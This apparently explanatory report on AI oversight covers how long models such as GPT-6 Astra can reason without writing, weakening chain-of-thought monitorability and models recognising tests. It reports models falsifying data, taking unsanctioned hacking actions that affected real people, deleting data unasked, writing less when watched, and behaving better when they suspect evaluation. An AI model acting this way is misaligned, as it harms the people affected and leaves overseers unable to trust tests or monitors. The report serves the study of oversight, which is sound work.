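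They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the estimate to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. On the new curve, Astra solves about 78% of two-minute problems and 22% of three-hour ones.

One reader objected that the zeros were assumed rather than measured. The authors replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra does best. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

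UK AISI found a similar jump using mathematics problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

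Astra's horizon varies widely between tasks, which a single figure does not show. Among the benchmarks in the follow-up that gave a usable estimate of their own, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours on detecting sabotage from a record of another agent's actions. The overall horizon also depends on the required success rate, and at 80% it is only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included.

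The horizon that matters for oversight is the one for planning something harmful. The nearest benchmark is a set of 97 open-ended questions on strategic scheming, where accuracy rose from 36% for GPT-5.5 to 85% for Astra. The data are too noisy to convert that score into a reliable time horizon. Readers of the follow-up disagreed about how much the overall figure matters. One argued that a person can start planning an escape with a few minutes of thought, and that a model on a long task can think for that long repeatedly. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for long-term planning if the company's safeguards were competent. The bounded-depth argument implies that repeated stretches of hidden thought in an ordinary transformer don't add up to one long hidden chain.

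Astra's results are compatible with a limit on depth. The model answered every question in a test that required up to ten lookups in a row, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. Ten lookups are very few compared with the thousands of operations that a single pass can perform in sequence. Earlier models may have had enough depth for such tasks but not learned to use it.

Models can also do more computation in parallel. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%. The numbers are unrelated to the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The effect varied between tasks, and adding ten numbers lowered the score on one of the scheming benchmarks by 14 points.

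### Why Astra writes less

OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model's chain of thought is substantially less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Most of the decline occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, and sometimes empty, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. It remained in a few tests because a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that change.

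Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI asked it to name an official known by a nickname while thinking about anything else, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That question needed little more than recall, so Astra did not have to write out any reasoning to answer it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI's tests had similar results, with recent models better at leaving out specified content when told to but still struggling to do so over tens of thousands of words.

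One possible cause is a change in architecture. Fortune (2026) covered press reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. Raschka, who writes about language models, called looping a tiny tweak and noted that two passes gave the best trade-off in the open looped model Nanbeige 4.2.

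These statements don't establish the cause. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and the comparison doesn't show whether Astra is deeper than Sol, the model it replaced. Depth might explain some of the difference between Astra and Sol if Sol is half as deep, but it can't if they are equally deep.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning and is correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing. But OpenAI's claim doesn't cover the cause of that ability, and the correlation doesn't show it either. OpenAI also believes that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and it is still investigating. Outsiders can't check any of this, which is why Redwood Research wants external verification of what companies disclose about their architectures.

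The cause of the jump matters for the bounded-depth argument. If depth caused it, a developer could limit it by limiting depth. If training taught the model to do more within the same depth, horizons could keep growing while the reported depth stayed the same.

### Tests that a model recognises

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p in situations it takes to be real and at rate q in those it takes to be tests. Let a be the share of test situations that it takes to be tests, and b the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. If the situations are otherwise alike, then

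rate in use − rate under test = (a − b)(p − q).

With a = 96%, b = 5%, p = 1% and q = 0, the auditor measures a rate of 0.04%, while the rate in use is 0.95%, about 24 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the auditor's estimate more precise but would not reduce the gap. The gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour.

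Researchers have many figures that bear on a. The 43% in this table is Anthropic's figure, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figures for GPT models come from OpenAI's system card, which includes tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research.

| Model | Test | What counted as awareness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | UK AISI | Considered whether it was being evaluated | 96% |
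| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs of test awareness, linked to a choice the model made | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo Research | Expressed awareness of a test in its reasoning | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of coding tasks at OpenAI | Signs of test awareness in its reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of coding tasks at OpenAI | Signs of test awareness in its reasoning | 2.8% |

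The rows use different criteria, so they can't be used to rank the models. A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. When the same test covered several models, the newer ones usually scored higher. Mythos 5.2, for example, scored 43% on a measure where Anthropic's earlier models scored 32–36%.

There is less evidence about b. OpenAI found that models reason about being graded, rewarded or monitored at almost the same rate in real use and in its replays. This is encouraging for the replays, which start from real conversations, but models may recognise invented scenarios as tests more easily.

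Most of these measurements rely on what a model writes, so the two assumptions are connected. If a model can do more reasoning without writing, it can also consider whether it is being tested and leave no written record. A fall in written suspicion could then mean that tests have become more realistic or only that the model writes down less of its reasoning. Anthropic's audits partly avoid this problem by examining internal activity. Even so, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

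### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The difference between p and q is much harder to measure. In the replays, OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks and counted flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had written about being tested, Astra received 57% fewer. Written suspicion of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, but the comparison can't rule out an effect from suspicion that neither model wrote down.

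Apollo Research was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Sampling theory would put Astra's rate in that test between about 0.10% and 0.27%. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to investigate.

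A direct experiment changes what the model believes and keeps the task the same. OpenAI came close to this in one test, in which telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write disproportionately less. This is evidence that believing it is watched can change what a model writes, but the test doesn't show whether that belief changes how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic's 43% doesn't measure that either. By definition, it counts cases in which awareness shaped a choice, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change.

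Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

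A stated belief that "this is only a test" may therefore be an excuse for an action rather than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, because it may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether to credit better training or awareness of being evaluated. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra took malicious actions beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment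 might be simulated, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions. The 30-fold difference between the two sets of instructions is a separate reason for caution, because tests can differ from real use in many such details even if the model never suspects it is being tested.

### What experts expected

UK AISI had warned in May 2026 that both assumptions might weaken. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit groups and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. They considered the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring, but said it was under significant pressure. They called the gaming of evaluations a growing threat to audits. They considered methods that examine a model's internal activity promising but not yet mature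 enough to compensate.

The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will replace today's designs, and about how much can be learned from scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving. These forecasts are judgements and cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. In Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* (2026), "likely" means a 55–75% chance within that period. By December, the institute had measurements as well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

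### Capability is not complexity

None of these tests measures how simple a model is. Three models could all follow ten lookups without an error, one by doing them in sequence in ten rounds, another by combining neighbouring lookups in parallel in four rounds, and a third by memorising a huge table of answers. They would have the same time horizon but very different depths and description lengths. Human time is also a poor guide to depth. A person would need about 20 steps to work out the parity of 20 bits, but a circuit of depth 5 can compute it.

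Tests can refute the claim that a task requires visible reasoning, but they can't prove it. If a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, that model doesn't need written reasoning for it. If the model fails, the problem may still have a shallow solution that the model hasn't learned or that a different prompt would bring out. A developer who relies on a model's failures has to repeat the tests for every new model, and Astra's results show how much can change from one model to the next.

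If a model can already recognise tests for other reasons, "follow the rules if this looks like a test" could be a short addition to its description. Evidence that a frontier model is simple would therefore not be enough to conclude that it behaves the same way in use as in tests.
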